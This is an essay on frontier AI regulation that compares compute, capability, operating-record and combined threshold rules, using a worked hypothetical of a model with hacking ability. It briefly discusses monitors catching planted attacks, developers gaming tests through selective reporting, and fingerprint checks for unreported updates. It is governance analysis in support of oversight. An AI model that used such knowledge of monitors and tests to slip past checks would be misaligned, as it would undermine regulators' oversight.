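Schuett and colleagues asked experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average answers favour a layered design:

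| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| There should be several types of threshold, based on different measures | 1.13 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute should identify systems that need closer scrutiny | 0.68 |
| A system over a risk threshold should face a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |
| Someone should check systems against the thresholds whenever a new version comes out | 1.30 |

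Support for compute as a filter came from outside industry. Private-sector respondents averaged −0.17 on that statement, and everyone else averaged 0.79. Companies would face the extra scrutiny, but they may also have known better how quickly training was becoming more efficient. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

### The missing step

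These designs set out when a developer must add safeguards but give little guidance on when it may remove them. Heim and Koessler would let a developer drop its precautions if tests show that the model is not dangerous. That does not help a developer whose model has a dangerous ability but whose safeguards have worked well for a year. The expert survey did not cover this case either. Toh and Jain's three-tier scheme is an exception, because a good incident history can widen access within a tier.

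If the law has no rule for relaxing safeguards, a careful developer has little to gain from building a good record. It may instead lobby for a higher threshold, which would loosen the rules for every developer, including those with no record.

Under aviation's mixed route to ETOPS approval, the FAA accepts a service record in place of some test flights but not in place of the design requirements. An AI law could similarly let a deployment record shorten a trial while keeping the safeguards against a dangerous ability compulsory.

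The FDA can approve some changes to a medical device's AI software in advance, such as retraining it on new data. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can submit a plan for specific future changes along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, changes outside the plan can still require a new submission.

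The plan has three parts, which would translate fairly easily into a plan for relaxing a frontier model's safeguards. The right-hand column is hypothetical:

| Part of the plan | For a medical device | For a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the changes | What the manufacturer will change, within what limits, and why | Offer the unrestricted model to 2,000 vetted companies instead of 200 |
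| Protocol for making them | Data, tests, pass marks and the procedure for updating devices | 250,000 sessions without a serious incident, and monitors that catch 59 out of 59 planted attacks |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together | What an attacker inside one of the 2,000 companies could do, and how quickly the developer could cut off access |

Catching 59 planted attacks out of 59 would show with 95% confidence that the monitors catch at least 95% of such attacks.

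The pass marks are agreed before testing, so the manufacturer cannot lower them after a disappointing result. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, says that a change must not go ahead if it fails the agreed criteria. A manufacturer that revises the plan will probably need a new authorisation.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps to diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for clearing people without it. The developer tested it on patients whose data had not been used in training, and checked that it did no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

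These plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI devices the agency authorised in 2024, or 16.7%.

These medical device plans would fit frontier AI imperfectly. A plan may cover only changes within the device's original intended use, and a general-purpose model has no narrow intended use. Regulators could instead define the boundary by ability, so an update that raised the model's score on a cyberattack test would fall outside the plan. The medical plans also rely mainly on tests of the new version, so lawmakers would have to add the operating record as a criterion.

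### A hypothetical model under four rules

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. In tests, the model breaks into 4 of 20 well-defended practice networks without human help. The developer gives 200 vetted companies an unrestricted version, with monitors watching for attacks. Over three months they run 300,000 sessions, and the developer finds no serious incident. It now wants to release the model to everyone. All the details of this case are invented, including the rules:

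| Rule | What the developer must do | What the three clean months change |
|---|---|---|
| Compute: duties begin above 10^26 FLOP | Nothing | Nothing |
| Capability: a model that breaks into more than one practice network in ten needs cyber safeguards before public release | Add the safeguards | Nothing |
| Record: a model may go public after three months and 250,000 sessions without a serious incident | Nothing more | The developer may release the unrestricted model to everyone |
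| Combined: developers above 10^25 FLOP or $1 billion in annual AI spending must test, add safeguards to match, and follow an approved plan for relaxing them | Add the safeguards before public release | The developer may offer the unrestricted version to 2,000 vetted companies, if its monitors also catch the planted attacks |

The compute rule does not depend on the test result. The developer could use almost another 4 × 10^25 FLOP to make the model better at hacking and still have no obligations under the rule, even without distillation or any other loophole. In Europe, the same model would already be at six times the threshold.

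The capability rule responds to the right fact, but a score of 4 out of 20 is imprecise, because the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. If it is 20%, the model has about a 21% chance in any one run of breaking into two networks or fewer, which would keep it under the threshold. At that rate, a developer that ran the test three times and reported only the lowest score would have an even chance of staying under the threshold, so the law would have to require developers to report every run. The capability rule would also treat a developer the same way after three months or three years without an incident as on the first day.

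Under the record rule, the developer could release a capable hacking tool to the public. By the rule of three, 300,000 clean sessions show that serious incidents occur in fewer than about 1 in 100,000 sessions. If the public ran 100 million sessions a month, there could still be 1,000 serious incidents a month. That estimate assumes the public would behave like 200 vetted companies, but criminals would not. The developer could also improve its record by choosing customers who only want help with spreadsheets, or by not looking hard for incidents.

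Under the combined rule, the filter catches the model, and the test then triggers the safeguards. The developer would still benefit from padding the record, but it would gain 1,800 more vetted customers rather than a public release. Its best move would be to get a low score on the hacking test, since everything after that depends on the score. The regulator should therefore spend most of its effort on checking that test. A clean record could also help the developer indirectly, if its lobbyists used it to argue that the capability threshold was too strict.

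### What the combined rule would cost

The regulator would have to check compute totals or accounts, judge the tests, approve safeguards and review plans for relaxing them. IMDRF expects change control plans to make the first review of a device more complex but reduce the number of applications later. The reduction could be large for AI, since five companies matching Google DeepMind's recent pace of four models in seven weeks would release about 150 a year. A regulator that reviewed each one separately would soon delay releases.

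Skilled reviewers are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist organisations employed only a few hundred people full-time to assess the safety of frontier AI. They suggest that technically knowledgeable regulators could quickly exempt some cases, though the quality of those exemptions would depend on the regulators' judgement.

Record requirements also favour companies that already have many customers. A service with 10 million sessions a day would reach 250,000 in 36 minutes, while a newcomer with 2,000 a day would need about four months. Also requiring a minimum number of weeks would stop the large company from finishing before anyone could notice a problem, but it would not speed up the newcomer. To help the newcomer, the law could accept more testing in place of part of the record, as ETOPS does, or allow a smaller expansion for a smaller record.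 An established company's old record should count only if it comes from a similar model under similar safeguards.

The hardest disputes would be over when a new version restarts the count. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers can make a model by fine-tuning or combining existing ones, or by connecting them to new software, so the law would struggle to define a new model. They would regulate the company instead and have it report regularly on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its models. This works for disclosure, which doesn't require the law to distinguish one model from the next, but not for an operating record, which has to cover a particular model.

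A law that required three months of deployment experience would need to restart the count after some changes to a model but not others. If every change restarted it, a developer that updated its model every two weeks would never reach three months, and it might put off repairs to avoid restarting the count. If no change did, the developer could earn permission with a weak model and then use that permission for a strong one.

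A change control plan could determine when an updated model keeps its deployment record. The developer would list in advance the kinds of update that preserve the record, such as a fix for a known fault, and the tests each must pass. An update that added a dangerous ability or weakened a safeguard would restart the record from zero. The EU's Code of Practice already has criteria for when one model is "similarly safe" to another, and Brundage and colleagues expect other rules to need something comparable. They also want audit findings to expire automatically when the main assumptions behind them stop being true.

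The developer would still know about a change before anyone else. Brundage and colleagues describe an early tool that looks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through the interface customers use. It could alert a regulator to an unreported update, but the regulator would have to find out whether the update mattered.
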